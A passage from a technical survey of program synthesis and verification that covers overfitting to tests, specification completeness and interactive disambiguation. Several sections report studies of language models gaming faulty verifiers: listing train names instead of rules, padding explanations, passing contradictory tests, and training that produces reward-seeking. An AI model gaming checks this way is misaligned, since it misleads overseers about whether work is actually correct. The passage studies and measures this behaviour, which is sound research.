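Prophet's model of what human patches look like also improved the search without enlarging the search space, and it helped most where the tests were weak. If a developer reviewed up to ten passing patches per defect from the standard space, Prophet's order would yield a correct patch for five defects outside PHP, where the tests were weaker, compared with an average of 2.1 for a random order. For PHP, the figures are 11 and 10.4.

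### Richer languages when a prover checks the answer

SPR and Prophet accept whatever passes the tests. In *Overfitting in Synthesis*, Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019) studied five synthesizers whose output must satisfy a prover instead. They changed only the grammar, the set of expressions a tool may use, testing six that ranged from simple equalities to arbitrary integer arithmetic. In each of the 180 problems, the synthesizer had to find a loop invariant, a statement that stays true through every pass of a loop and is strong enough to prove a claim about the result.

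A richer grammar contains every answer that a poorer one does. But when given a richer grammar, all five tools failed to solve within 30 minutes some problems that they could solve with a poorer one. Adding multiplication by a constant made one tool, CVC4, fail on 21 such problems.

A larger space takes longer to search, but Padhi and colleagues suspected that overfitting also slowed synthesis. These tools use counterexample-guided synthesis, so each wrong candidate adds one more round with the prover. If a richer grammar offers more wrong candidates that fit the examples collected so far, the number of rounds should rise. Padhi and colleagues counted the rounds in the tool LoopInvGen, comparing successful runs on the same problem with different grammars. The richer grammar was slower in 65% of the comparisons. Among those slower runs, the number of rounds stayed the same in 67% and rose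 in 27%, so overfitting contributed to a substantial minority of the slowdowns.

On one problem, LoopInvGen needed 19 rounds and 0.32 seconds with a grammar that allowed only comparisons. With addition and subtraction it needed 57 rounds, and with full integer arithmetic it needed 88 rounds and 68 seconds. With the full arithmetic grammar, it produced intermediate conditions such as y(m − 1) = m, which are unlikely to hold beyond the few examples they fit, and it ended with the same invariant it had found in 57 rounds with a smaller grammar.

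Padhi and colleagues also proved that no fixed number of examples is enough for every grammar. For any number m, once the grammar is rich enough, every learner of this kind faces some problem that it needs more than m examples to solve.

The prover rejected every wrong candidate, so here the richer grammar slowed the search but did not lead to wrong answers. If a fixed list of examples had replaced the prover, nothing would have rejected a wrong candidate that fitted the list. SPR and Prophet were in that position when their conditions became more expressive. For tools with a prover, Padhi and colleagues suggest searching several grammars side by side, so that a small grammar can produce a simple answer while the search through the richer ones continues. A version of LoopInvGen that interleaves grammars ran five times as fast, on average, as the winner of a 2018 competition in invariant synthesis.

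### Training a model against a faulty verifier

In the searches above, the source of candidates stays much the same throughout. Training changes the source, because a model that earns reward for a trick becomes more likely to try it again. The rising reward in Tan's runs may be an example, but Tan had no matching runs with a sound reward to compare them with. Three studies in 2026 made that comparison, each by changing only the verifier.

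In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) used puzzles about trains. A model is given a list of trains, each described by its cars and labelled eastbound or westbound, and must write a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". An ordinary verifier checks whether the rule gives every train the right label. A model can pass this check by listing the eastbound trains by name ("train0 is eastbound, train3 is eastbound", and so on).

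Helff and colleagues' stricter verifier gives every train and car a new name and applies the same answer again, so a rule about red cars still works but a list of old names fails. They trained two copies of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, for about 500 steps each. When the ordinary verifier supplied the reward, scores on both verifiers rose together until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept climbing while the stricter one levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. When the stricter verifier supplied the reward, the gap stayed near zero. Only the verifier differed between the runs, so this is good evidence that the faulty reward caused the gaming, at least for this trick and this small model.

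Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, ran a similar comparison on ordinary programming exercises and found no growth in gaming. Zhang trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 short Python tasks. One set of runs used the original tests, about three per task, as the reward, and the other used about 105 extra tests per task instead. Before training, Zhang preregistered that a loss of less than 1.5 percentage points from using the original tests would count as negligible.

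After 400 steps, the models trained on the extra tests were 0.20 points ahead of those trained on the original tests on held-out tasks, with an upper bound of 0.75. Zhang audited 2,821 programs that the original tests rewarded but that failed the extra tests, and found that about 48% were actually wrong. The rate of these wrong programs reached its long-run level within the first few steps and didn't rise, even when Zhang doubled the length of training. Untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs, which looked like ordinary mistakes rather than exploits. Two other small models gave similar results. Zhang concludes that training rewarded errors the models already made and did not teach them to exploit the tests. Zhang limits this conclusion to small models, short tasks and short training.

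A third study helps to explain when a faulty verifier does harm. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role, and there are only 124,416 possible combinations. A computer can therefore work out exactly which features determine each decision. The true reward is mainly:

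F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the cited features that matter, and R is the share of a sufficient set of reasons that the explanation includes. If three features determine the decision and the model cites just those three, the explanation scores 1. If the model cites eight features, including those three, P falls to 3/8 and the score drops to about 0.55.

Arunkumar and colleagues then replaced this reward with flawed versions. One depended only on whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so it did not penalize citing extra features. In 150 steps the model learned to pad its explanations, and the two runs ended with averages of 7.5 and 8.6 cited features. The flawed reward finished at 0.940, while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true reward instead raised it to 0.871.

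Another flawed verifier checked only whether the explanation stated the right decision, not the reasons for it. It was no better than chance at ranking good explanations above bad ones, yet the model did not learn to pad. Every answer soon got full marks, so 137 of the 150 steps gave the model nothing to learn from. Random errors in the reward weakened learning, but a language model judge did no measurable harm. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the padding experiment with other models and settings, the loss was positive in all ten runs and exceeded two standard errors in seven, but its size varied too much to predict.

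### Which tricks training spreads

Padding and lists of trains became more common during training, while the wrong programs in Zhang's runs did not. The Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, suggests a reason. If outputs pass on a trait unchanged, one round of selection changes its average level s̄ by:

Δs̄ = Cov(w, s) / w̄

Here w is the rate at which an output multiplies, which in training depends on its reward, and w̄ is the average rate. The trait spreads if outputs that have it receive more reward than average, even if the trait doesn't contribute to the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this in an experiment where reward depends on a separate quality of the output. Traits positively correlated with that quality became more common, and negatively correlated traits became less common.

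For a trick that always passes, the equation takes a simple form. Let p be the share of attempts that use the trick, and r the chance that an honest attempt passes. If attempts multiply in proportion to their reward, the share in the next round is:

p′ = p / (p + (1 − p) · r)

Suppose 1% of attempts use the trick at first. If honest attempts pass one time in ten, the trick accounts for 91% of attempts after three rounds. If they pass nine times in ten, the trick takes about 66 rounds to reach that share. Skill at the real task slows the spread of the trick but does not stop it, as long as the trick is more reliable than honest work. Actual training is messier, but the arithmetic shows why the danger is greatest when the task is hard and the loophole is easy.

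Listing trains works on every puzzle of that type, as padding does on every request. But a wrong program that passes the tests for one Python exercise usually won't help with the next, and it scores no higher than a correct program would. This probably explains part of the difference between the results, though the models and tasks also differed.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, offers a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will score well and acts accordingly. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to reach a similar hypothesis, that enough variety in the training tasks lets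 reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at first.

Meinke (2026) points out in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* that reward-seeking and gaming can occur separately. A model that decides against faking its test results only because it expects a grader to notice is reward-seeking, but it has not gamed anything. GenProg's programs gamed their tests without any representation of a reward.

Evidence on whether training produces reward-seeking is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, compared four stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training, so the main variable was the amount of training. Each version was taught that its grader rewarded one behavior while its users or developers wanted another, and later versions were more likely to do what the grader rewarded. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji,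 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3 before and after RLVR and found no such effect. That was one person's course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that training doesn't always produce the effect.

### Whether more capable models game less

A more capable model can pass honestly more often, so it has fewer occasions to use a trick. In *SpecBench*, stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and held-out tests. In Helff and colleagues' comparison of finished models, the strongest one also did best. They gave each model 1,000 train puzzles, 250 of them in the hardest group, and counted a shortcut whenever an answer passed the ordinary verifier but failed after the renaming.

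| Model | Hardest puzzles solved | Shortcuts on the hardest puzzles | Shortcuts on all puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |

Skill alone cannot explain how often these models took shortcuts. GPT-5 and the high-effort Mini solved similar shares of the hardest puzzles, yet Mini took 59 shortcuts and GPT-5 took one, even though GPT-5 failed half of those puzzles. Helff and colleagues suggest that smaller models understand the task's purpose less well, which fits the results for GPT-5 and Nano. They also suggest that larger models fall back on lists when a puzzle is too hard for them, but GPT-5 did this only once in about 125 failures, which is weak support. Differences in training could also be responsible,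 but Helff and colleagues could only presume how OpenAI had trained these models.

The three rows for Mini show the same model reasoning for different lengths of time. When it reasoned longer, it produced more correct answers and more shortcuts, as one would expect if finding either takes some search.

Helff and colleagues describe shortcuts as specific to models trained with RLVR, because none of the models trained without it took any. But two Olmo 3 models trained with RLVR took none either. Olmo 3.1, which had the same training as the larger of the two but for longer, took 13 in 1,000. We would expect an increase if longer training against a faulty verifier encourages gaming, but this one is small.

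GPT-5's restraint on these puzzles does not carry over to every task. In *ImpossibleBench*, it passed more than half of the software tasks with contradictory tests. Those tasks had no honest solution, while a puzzle too hard for GPT-5 still has one, and this difference may matter.

The few shortcuts GPT-5 did take may be harder to spot. GPT-5 Mini answered one puzzle with a bare list of trains. In another, GPT-5 wrote what looked like a general rule, that a train is eastbound if it has one of several cars, but it identified each car by name. A reader skimming the answer could easily mistake this for a real rule, though renaming the cars shows that it isn't one.

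## Measuring and testing how complete a specification is

Helff and colleagues knew which trick to look for, so they could catch models that listed trains by name. Designers seldom know in advance which wrong programs their specification accepts. Researchers have developed ways to find some of these programs and to estimate how many wrong answers a specification accepts.

### Scoring a specification with right and wrong outputs

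A specification is sound if it accepts every intended output and complete if it rejects every other output. A sample of outputs gives an estimate of each:

soundness ≈ right outputs accepted ÷ right outputs tried

completeness ≈ wrong outputs rejected ÷ wrong outputs tried

In *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, Lahiri (2024) takes the correct outputs from a problem's existing tests and uses a script to mutate them, making small random changes such as dropping a list element or adding a few units to a number. Dafny's verifier then checks whether the postcondition accepts each output, because a computer can't simply run a clause such as "for every integer".

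The table shows this method applied to GPT-4's specification for finding the elements that two arrays share, with [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10] as the example. The original specification rules out outputs with unshared or repeated elements, and the repaired version also rules out outputs that omit shared elements.

| Output | Right or wrong | GPT-4's specification | Repaired specification |
|---|---|---|---|
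| [4, 5] | Right | Accepts | Accepts |
| [5, 4] | Right | Accepts | Accepts |
| [4] | Wrong | Accepts | Rejects |
| [5] | Wrong | Accepts | Rejects |
| [6] | Wrong | Rejects | Rejects |
| [4, 5, 9] | Wrong | Rejects | Rejects |
| [4, 5, 5] | Wrong | Rejects | Rejects |
| Soundness | | 2 ÷ 2 = 1 | 2 ÷ 2 = 1 |
| Completeness | | 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6 | 5 ÷ 5 = 1 |

Lahiri's tool also gave GPT-4's specification 0.6 for completeness, because the specification accepts [4] and [5]. The score depends heavily on which wrong outputs are in the sample. Adding twenty more lists that contain a stray 9 would raise it to 23 ÷ 25, or 0.92, with no change to the specification. GPT-4's specification also accepts the empty list, but the sample doesn't include it because dropping one element from [4, 5] can't produce it. *SpecRL* (2026) therefore uses a language model to generate wrong outputs that a weak specification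 might accept, such as answers that are off by one.

The tool could handle 64 of the 153 specifications in the collection. People had already labelled these as strong or weak, and a completeness score of about 0.66 separated the two groups with few exceptions. At least three specifications labelled strong were weak. One was for a function that should return the largest difference between any two elements of a list, but it accepted any number at least that large. The soundness check also exposed mistakes in the tests, including one that gave 25 as the cube of 5.

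### Proving that a specification allows a second answer

*DafnyCert* replaces the sample with a proof wherever it can. A specification allows at most one output for each input if Dafny can prove:

∀x, y₁, y₂. Pre(x) ∧ Post(x, y₁) ∧ Post(x, y₂) → y₁ = y₂

To show that a specification is incomplete, *DafnyCert* needs a second program that meets the specification and an input on which the two programs disagree. It finds the second program by mutating the first with an extended version of the tool from *MutDafny* (2025). Programmers have long evaluated test suites by planting small faults in a program and counting how many the tests catch. *MutDafny* applies this method to formal specifications by checking whether the faulty programs, called mutants, still verify. A mutant that verifies may behave the same as the original, so *DafnyCert* also runs both programs on up to 200 inputs and looks for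 a difference.

One specification was for a program that calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. Its postcondition required only that the answer not be negative, so a program that always returns 0 passed verification. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462.

Of 3,910 verified programs from two benchmarks, 3,323 had weak specifications, meaning that they allowed more than one output. Many of these had been labelled adequate. In one benchmark, a language model had produced 359 supposedly strong specifications for files with a single program, and 252 of them were weak. In a sample of 431 weak specifications, 68.7% accepted a program that only returned default values, such as 0. The programs are benchmark exercises, so the proportions may differ for industrial code.

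A specification can permit more than one output and still be correct. The repaired specification for shared elements allows both [4, 5] and [5, 4], and the user would accept either. Permitting only one output doesn't guarantee correctness, since *DafnyCert* found a specification that determined a single answer for every input, but not the answer the task description asked for.

### Counterexample-guided synthesis

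Counterexample-guided synthesis, which Souper and STOKE use, feeds each input on which a candidate fails back into the search. Błądek, Krawiec and Swan (2018), in *Counterexample-Driven Genetic Programming*, illustrate it with a program that should return the larger of two integers. If o is the output, the postcondition is:

o ≥ x ∧ o ≥ y ∧ (o = x ∨ o = y)

1. **Propose.** The search offers a candidate that passes the tests collected so far. At the start there are none, so it may offer "if y ≥ x then x else y", which returns the smaller number.
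2. **Verify.** The solver looks for an input that breaks the postcondition and finds x = −1, y = 0. The candidate returns −1, which is less than 0.
3. **Add the failing input.** From now on, a candidate must return 0 for this input.
4. **Repeat.** The search might next try "return y", which passes the new test but fails on x = 1, y = 0. With that input added, "if x ≥ y then x else y" passes both tests. The solver finds no counterexample, so the search stops.

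This works well because checking a given program is much easier than finding one. To check P, the solver only has to look for a single input x that satisfies Pre(x) ∧ ¬Post(x, P(x)). To find P directly, it would have to search for a program and reason about every input at once, which is practical only for very short programs.

Błądek and colleagues use genetic programming, the kind of evolutionary search in GenProg, for the first step. Each counterexample becomes a test, and the number of tests a program passes serves as a graded score, which a yes-or-no verifier cannot provide. If only programs with perfect scores go to the verifier, one very hard test can stall the search, so the team also tried verifying programs that passed a smaller share of the tests.

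A counterexample provides only an input, without the correct output that an ordinary test needs. The solver can compute that output if the specification allows only one. If the specification only requires "a number greater than 0", the solver has to check each result separately, which is slow. Before starting, Błądek and colleagues therefore use the solver to check whether two different outputs could satisfy the postcondition. *DafnyCert* later used the same check to measure a specification's strength. Their method reliably found provably correct programs for problems with integers and text. It was slower than two exact synthesizers but produced smaller programs.

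Helmuth, Pantridge and colleagues (2024), in *Generational Computation Reduction in Informal Counterexample-Driven Genetic Programming*, use examples instead of a formula, because no solver can verify every program with unrestricted loops. The user supplies 100 to 250 examples, and the search begins with ten of them. When a program passes all the active examples, the system tests it on the rest and adds one that the program fails to the active set. The basic version did somewhat worse than a search that used every example from the start. A version that also added a failing example at least every 25 generations did better on many problems. It solved a Scrabble-scoring task in 50 of 100 runs, up from 13, though it did slightly worse on a few easy tasks. They counted a run as successful only if its program also passed a set of unseen tests.

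Counterexample-guided synthesis checks a program only against the formula, so it cannot detect when the formula fails to capture the designer's intent. If the designer forgot the clause (o = x ∨ o = y) when specifying the maximum program, the solver would accept a program that returns |x| + |y|.

### Tests from another source

One ordinary example would expose that mistake, since the larger of 4 and 3 is 4 but the program returns 7. The example helps because it comes from someone's knowledge of the right answer rather than from the faulty formula.

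*SWE-Proof* uses the official fix for each software issue as its outside source. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote fixes that passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. For each of these fixes, a language model tried to write a new test that the official fix passed and Claude's fix failed. With these tests added, the share of tasks with a passing fix fell to 58.2%. Tests tailored to each fix thus rejected about three in ten of the fixes that had passed, compared with one in five for *SWE-ABS*. Some of the rejected fixes in both cases may have been acceptable.

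In *VeriScale*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) enlarged the test suites of Verina, a benchmark in which models write specifications and programs in Lean. The average task went from about 6 correct input-output pairs and 13 wrong outputs to about 370 and 1,114. To get the wrong outputs, they had several models write specifications and a stronger model write incorrect programs that satisfied them. They ran these programs and kept each output that the faulty specification accepted but that differed from the reference program's output.

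The seven incorrect programs for a sorting task included one that reversed the list and another that returned only zeros. The input [0, −1, −2, −3, −4] exposes all of them except the one that reversed the list, because reversing a descending list sorts it correctly.

On the enlarged suites, GPT-5.5's score for writing programs fell from 96.83% to 86.24%, and its score for writing specifications fell from 68.78% to 44.44%. The original suites had missed more errors in specifications than in programs. The model calls to build the new tests cost $58.89. Bai and colleagues also made a smaller version of the enlarged suite, with about 14 times as many tests as the original. Compared with the original suite, evaluating programs on it took 5% longer and evaluating specifications took 38% longer. This method requires a correct reference program for every task, which a benchmark has but someone commissioning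 a new program usually doesn't.

### Using a synthesizer as an adversary

Even without a reference program, a designer can ask a synthesizer for the program that satisfies the specification and is shortest or uses the least computation. If that program does nothing useful, the designer has found a gap before relying on the specification. For the ladder specification, the shortest program would be "return 0".

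Agrawal (2026), in *When Correctness Feedback Erases Evidence*, tested how well language models can exploit incomplete specifications. Agrawal removed or relaxed one postcondition in each of 12 Verus specifications. Four models then had to write programs that met the weakened specifications but did the tasks wrongly. A program counted only if it verified under the weakened specification, failed to verify under the full one, and gave a wrong answer on at least one official test.

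With three independent attempts, the models succeeded in 59.0% of trials. When they were shown the verifier and test results from the previous attempt, the rate fell to 27.1%, even though the prompt still asked for a wrong program. The rate was 49.3% with blank feedback in the same format, so the content of the feedback accounted for most of the drop. Agrawal argues that such feedback leads models to correct the wrong program, which removes the evidence. The effect did not appear in the available tests with Dafny and Lean, so it may be specific to this set-up.

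The wrong programs helped repair the specifications. When Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs for the weakened specifications, 42 of 48 verified, but only 14 still did once Agrawal restored the missing clause. After a model used wrong programs found without feedback to repair the specifications, 39 of 48 attempts succeeded, compared with 44 with the full specifications.

An adversary can also raise false alarms, because a program it writes that passes verification may be correct. *SWE-Proof* checks for this by turning such a program into a software fix and running the project's tests. In one case, Django was supposed to clear an object's identifier after deleting the object from the database. A language model wrote 20 programs intended to satisfy the specification without doing the job properly. The verifier rejected 18, including one that deleted the object and then looped forever, and the tools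 could not translate another. The remaining program verified and passed all 41 tests, so it was a legitimate alternative fix.

These attacks can test only what the specification represents. In another Django task, a user could crash a date form by entering the year 1234567821345678. The official fix makes the form return the text "0-0-0", which it then rejects as invalid. Claude's fix returned "1234567821345678-1-1", which failed the hidden tests. The specification represented the result only as "valid date" or "fallback", so both fixes satisfied it, and the proof succeeded on the first attempt.

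In a separate run on the same task, Claude wrote a similar specification. Three auditing models judged it sound and complete for the behaviour it modelled, but rejected it because it left out the returned text. Of the specifications Claude wrote for *SWE-Proof*, 42.5% omitted some behaviour that the issue required, while only 3.9% failed the narrower completeness check.

### SpecGuard and tests that contradict the task

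Tests can also be unsound, as in *ImpossibleBench*, where they contradicted the task and left coding agents with no honest way to pass. Biyani and Dvijotham (2026), in *SpecGuard*, present a system that tries to prove the contradiction before an agent starts work. It uses a language model in three roles:

1. The first agent reads the task description and the code, but not the tests. It writes a specification in Lean that can compute the right output for a given input.
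2. The second agent translates the tests into Lean and is told not to correct them.
3. The third agent writes a connector, which supplies each test's input to the specification and compares the result with the value that the test demands.

Lean then checks for a conflict. In one task, Django should print years with four digits, so that year 1 becomes "0001". An altered test demanded "001". Lean ran the specification, got "0001" and proved that the test must fail. The general claim is:

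¬∃f. Spec(f) ∧ Test(f)

No program f can satisfy both the specification and the tests. The proof covers only the Lean versions, so someone still has to judge whether they match the original description and tests.

Biyani and Dvijotham altered the tests of 349 SWE-bench tasks, much as *ImpossibleBench* had done. The table shows SpecGuard's results with four models and those of a judge that read the task and tests but did not use formal specifications. False alarms are conflicts reported for the unaltered tasks.

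| System | Conflicts found | Found with a Lean proof | Wrongly cleared | Inconclusive | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGuard, GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0% | 51.1% | 8.1% | 34.9% | 6.0% |
| SpecGuard, Claude Opus 5 | 70.5% | 47.0% | 4.3% | 25.2% | 3.4% |
| SpecGuard, Claude Fable 5 | 72.8% | 49.6% | 6.6% | 20.6% | 4.0% |
| SpecGuard, Kimi K3 | 58.5% | 47.9% | 8.6% | 33.0% | 12.0% |
| Judge, GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.2% | None | 39.8% | 0% | 2.3% |

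With the same model, the judge found slightly more conflicts than SpecGuard and raised fewer false alarms. But SpecGuard wrongly cleared far fewer tasks, mainly because its result was often inconclusive. If a user held back the inconclusive tasks as well as the flagged ones, SpecGuard with GPT-5.6 Sol would stop about 92% of the conflicted tasks, but also about 24% of the sound ones. SpecGuard was cheaper, at $0.26 per task against $0.84, because the judge's verdict was a majority vote of five runs.

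The proofs are not always informative. A Lean expert reviewed 60 of them and found that 52 faithfully represented the task, 2 were weak and 6 were spurious. In one of the spurious cases, the verdict was correct, but the connector had returned "false" without checking what the test required. Of 99 wrong verdicts that Biyani and Dvijotham examined, 69% came from the connector and none from Lean's proof checking.

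Some inconclusive verdicts were correct. In 51 of the 349 tasks, the altered test concerned behaviour that the description didn't mention. For example, one issue was about stacking matrices, but the altered test checked matrix multiplication. SpecGuard also did poorly on tasks that depended on stored test data or needed a long algorithm.

SpecGuard found nine of 22 genuine conflicts from recent GitHub projects, eight of them with a Lean proof. It wrongly cleared one and was inconclusive on the other twelve. Although it misses many conflicts, a user can recheck each proof without trusting the model that wrote it, which is not possible with a judge's opinion.

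### What a complete specification costs

SpecGuard's specifications can be as long as ordinary programs. For a task involving Punycode, which encodes international domain names in plain letters, the model wrote about 190 lines of Lean that carried out the whole encoding. Another specification used 192 lines to parse dates in three formats. Specifications like these are second implementations, and they can contain their own mistakes.

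A specification can also reveal the answer to the program it is meant to check. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) has one language model write a specification for a set of eligibility rules and another write a program that should work out the same rules independently. The program can pass by calling the specification's own eligibility test, so an audit looks for such calls and removes those cases from the results. The farm program that Tan found passed in the same way.

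Sometimes a specification cannot be complete without revealing the solution. In one *SWE-Proof* task, a function in the scikit-learn library returned a list of probability thresholds whose first entry could be greater than 1. The fix suggested in the issue was to cap that entry at 1, but the maintainers changed it to infinity, and the hidden tests require infinity. Any specification that enforces this has to mention infinity, which reveals the entire fix. *SWE-Proof* kept the task and recorded that the specification discloses more than the issue does.

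Claude's success rate rose from 85.0% to about 95% when *SWE-Proof* gave it correct specifications. Part of the gain came from learning which functions to change, since that information alone raised the rate to 88.2%. On some tasks, the specification also supplied details that the issue lacked. When Claude wrote its own specifications, the rate stayed between 83.8% and 85.6%.

The cost is much lower when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. Factoring is a clearer case than sorting. Splitting 8,051 into two smaller whole numbers takes some searching, but checking the answer 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. The specification needs only two conditions:

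p × q = n, with 1 < p < n

The second condition is needed because a program could otherwise return 1 and 8,051. With both conditions, the specification rejects every wrong answer for any n, but it doesn't describe how to find the factors.

Such specifications work because a short mathematical property separates right answers from wrong ones. Other behaviors, such as a date form returning "0-0-0" or a list of thresholds beginning with infinity, are conventions the developers chose. They don't follow from any such property, so a complete specification has to include them explicitly.

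## Inferring what the user meant

Few users write down every convention a program should follow. In programming by example, the user supplies only a few input-output pairs, and the tool has to find the intended program among the many that fit them.

### One example and three programs

Suppose a spreadsheet has a column of names, and the user types "Mr Feynman" next to "Richard Feynman". *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (Pu, Ellis and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to show two ways a tool like FlashFill can go wrong. The table lists both, followed by the program the user probably wants.

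| Program | Richard Feynman | Stephen Wolfram | Robert Hooke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always write "Mr Feynman" | Mr Feynman | Mr Feynman | Mr Feynman |
| Write "M", the first letter of the first name in lower case, a space and the last name | Mr Feynman | Ms Wolfram | Mr Hooke |
| Write "Mr", a space and the last name | Mr Feynman | Mr Wolfram | Mr Hooke |

All three programs satisfy the specification. A designer can discourage the first by penalizing stored text, but this penalty also favours the second over the third, because the second takes its "r" from "Richard" instead of storing it. One earlier system had such a penalty and produced "Ms Wolfram".

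### Storing and ranking the candidates

As many as 10⁵⁰ programs may fit, according to *Interactive Program Synthesis* (Le, Perelman and colleagues, 2017), so a tool cannot list them all. Instead, it stores the programs' parts in a structure called a version space algebra. Suppose the output has four pieces ("M", "r", the space and "Feynman") and the tool knows five ways to produce each. It stores 20 parts, which combine into 5⁴ = 625 programs. With 40 pieces, it would store 200 parts, which combine into about 10²⁸ programs.

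When the user gives a second example, the tool keeps only the programs that fit both. Le and colleagues speed this up by treating the surviving programs as a small programming language and searching only within it. The tool can also group the programs by their output on a given row, which shows where they disagree.

To choose among the survivors, the tool ranks them:

P(program | examples) ∝ P(program) if the program fits the examples, and 0 otherwise

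P(program), the prior, is the weight a program has before the tool receives any examples. Designers can set these weights by hand, but Gulwani and colleagues describe this as slow, error-prone work that may need to be redone if the programming language changes.

A tool can also learn the weights from past tasks that have many examples each. A program counts as correct if it fits every example of a task and wrong if it fits only some. Training adjusts the weights to rank at least one correct program above all the wrong ones. For FlashFill, the learned ranking worked significantly better than the earlier handmade ones.

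Le and colleagues call ranking "not a complete solution". FlashFill's designers expected users to check the results and correct mistakes, which is hard in a long spreadsheet. Le and colleagues quote the Excel textbook author John Walkenbach, who warned that FlashFill could produce "lots of bad data" because people would check a few cells and assume the rest were right. Reading the program doesn't help much either. "If you can understand this, you're a better person than I am," a Microsoft-recognized expert wrote of one synthesized program.

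### Asking about a case where the programs disagree

The tool can also ask the user for more information. The most useful question concerns a distinguishing input, on which two surviving programs give different answers:

P₁(x) ≠ P₂(x)

In the table, "Stephen Wolfram" separates all three programs, while "Robert Hooke" separates only the first from the other two. A user picking the next example without help may well choose Hooke, see the right answer and stop. Le and colleagues therefore added a component that finds ambiguities among the remaining programs and turns them into questions. It scores each question by how much the answer would narrow the choice, and asks only if the score is high enough.

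Requests in ordinary language are ambiguous too. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. The user may want [1, 2, 3, 4], with one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], with every repeated number gone.

TiCoder, a system by Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, applies distinguishing inputs to such requests. Earlier synthesizers could use a solver to find these inputs, but Fakhoury and colleagues consider this unworkable for a general-purpose language such as Python. In TiCoder, a language model writes both the candidate programs and a set of possible tests. TiCoder runs every test on every program and gives each test a score:

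score = min(a, b) ÷ max(a, b)

Here a is the number of programs that pass the test and b is the number that fail. A test that splits 100 programs evenly scores 1, and it eliminates half of them whatever the user answers. A test that 90 programs pass and 10 fail scores 0.11, and one that all 100 pass scores 0. TiCoder shows the user the highest-scoring test and asks whether it is right, then discards the programs that conflict with the answer.

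Fakhoury and colleagues tried this on 15 programmers, most of them PhD students. Each participant did three short tasks that required finding the correct program among five candidates or saying that none was correct. They did one task without questions, one with two tests to approve or reject, and one with two inputs for which they had to supply the right output.

| | No questions | Approve or reject a test | Supply the output |
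|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks done correctly | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Reported mental load (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |

The gain in correctness from approving or rejecting tests was statistically significant, as were both reductions in mental load. The other gain in correctness and the differences in time were not significant. The researchers chose tests that would eliminate one or two of the five candidates, so the study shows how much well-chosen tests can help, but not how often a tool would find them. The study also gave participants a description of each task, so they were matching programs to someone else's intent.

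Supplying an output is harder than judging one. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0, so the answer for [1, 2, 4, 6] is 0. Everyone shown 0 as the proposed answer approved it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. Such a mistake makes TiCoder discard the correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues add that some people might also have approved 3 if the tool had proposed it.

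Another experiment simulated a user who never makes mistakes, by taking the answers from a reference program. On a set of short Python problems, the language model GPT-4-32k got 67.1% right on its first attempt. It got 81.6% right when the simulated user approved or rejected one test, and 84.8% when the user supplied one output instead. Supplying outputs therefore worked better for the simulated user. It seemed to work worse for real people, but a study of 15 people is too small to settle that.

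### Reasoning about why the user chose an example

A tool can also extract more information from the examples it already has. Linguists use the term pragmatics for how listeners work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. If someone says that some of the apples are red, we usually infer that not all are, because otherwise the speaker would have said "all". Pu and colleagues apply this to program synthesis by considering why a user who wanted a given program would have chosen these examples rather than others.

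They illustrate the calculation with a row of four cells. The user is thinking of an unbroken segment of filled cells and describes it by saying whether particular cells are filled or empty. If the user says first that cell 2 is filled and then that cell 3 is, four segments fit: cells 2–3, 1–3, 2–4 and 1–4. A literal synthesizer gives each a probability of 1/4.

The pragmatic synthesizer assumes that the user favours statements that would help a literal synthesizer find the right segment:

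P(segment | examples) ∝ P(examples | segment)

For the segment 2–3, the user could start with any of four true statements: cell 1 is empty, cell 2 is filled, cell 3 is filled, or cell 4 is empty. Each leaves six possible segments, so they are equally helpful, and the user picks "cell 2 is filled" with probability 1/4. After that, "cell 1 is empty" would leave three segments, while "cell 3 is filled" and "cell 4 is empty" would each leave four. The literal synthesizer's chances of guessing right would then be 1/3, 1/4 and 1/4, so the user picks "cell 3 is filled" with probability:

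(1/4) ÷ (1/3 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 0.3

The table repeats this for the other segments. The last column divides each product by the sum of all four.

| Intended segment | States cell 2 first | Then states cell 3 | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells 2–3 | 0.250 | 0.300 | 0.075 | 0.31 |
| Cells 1–3 | 0.222 | 0.300 | 0.067 | 0.28 |
| Cells 2–4 | 0.222 | 0.231 | 0.051 | 0.21 |
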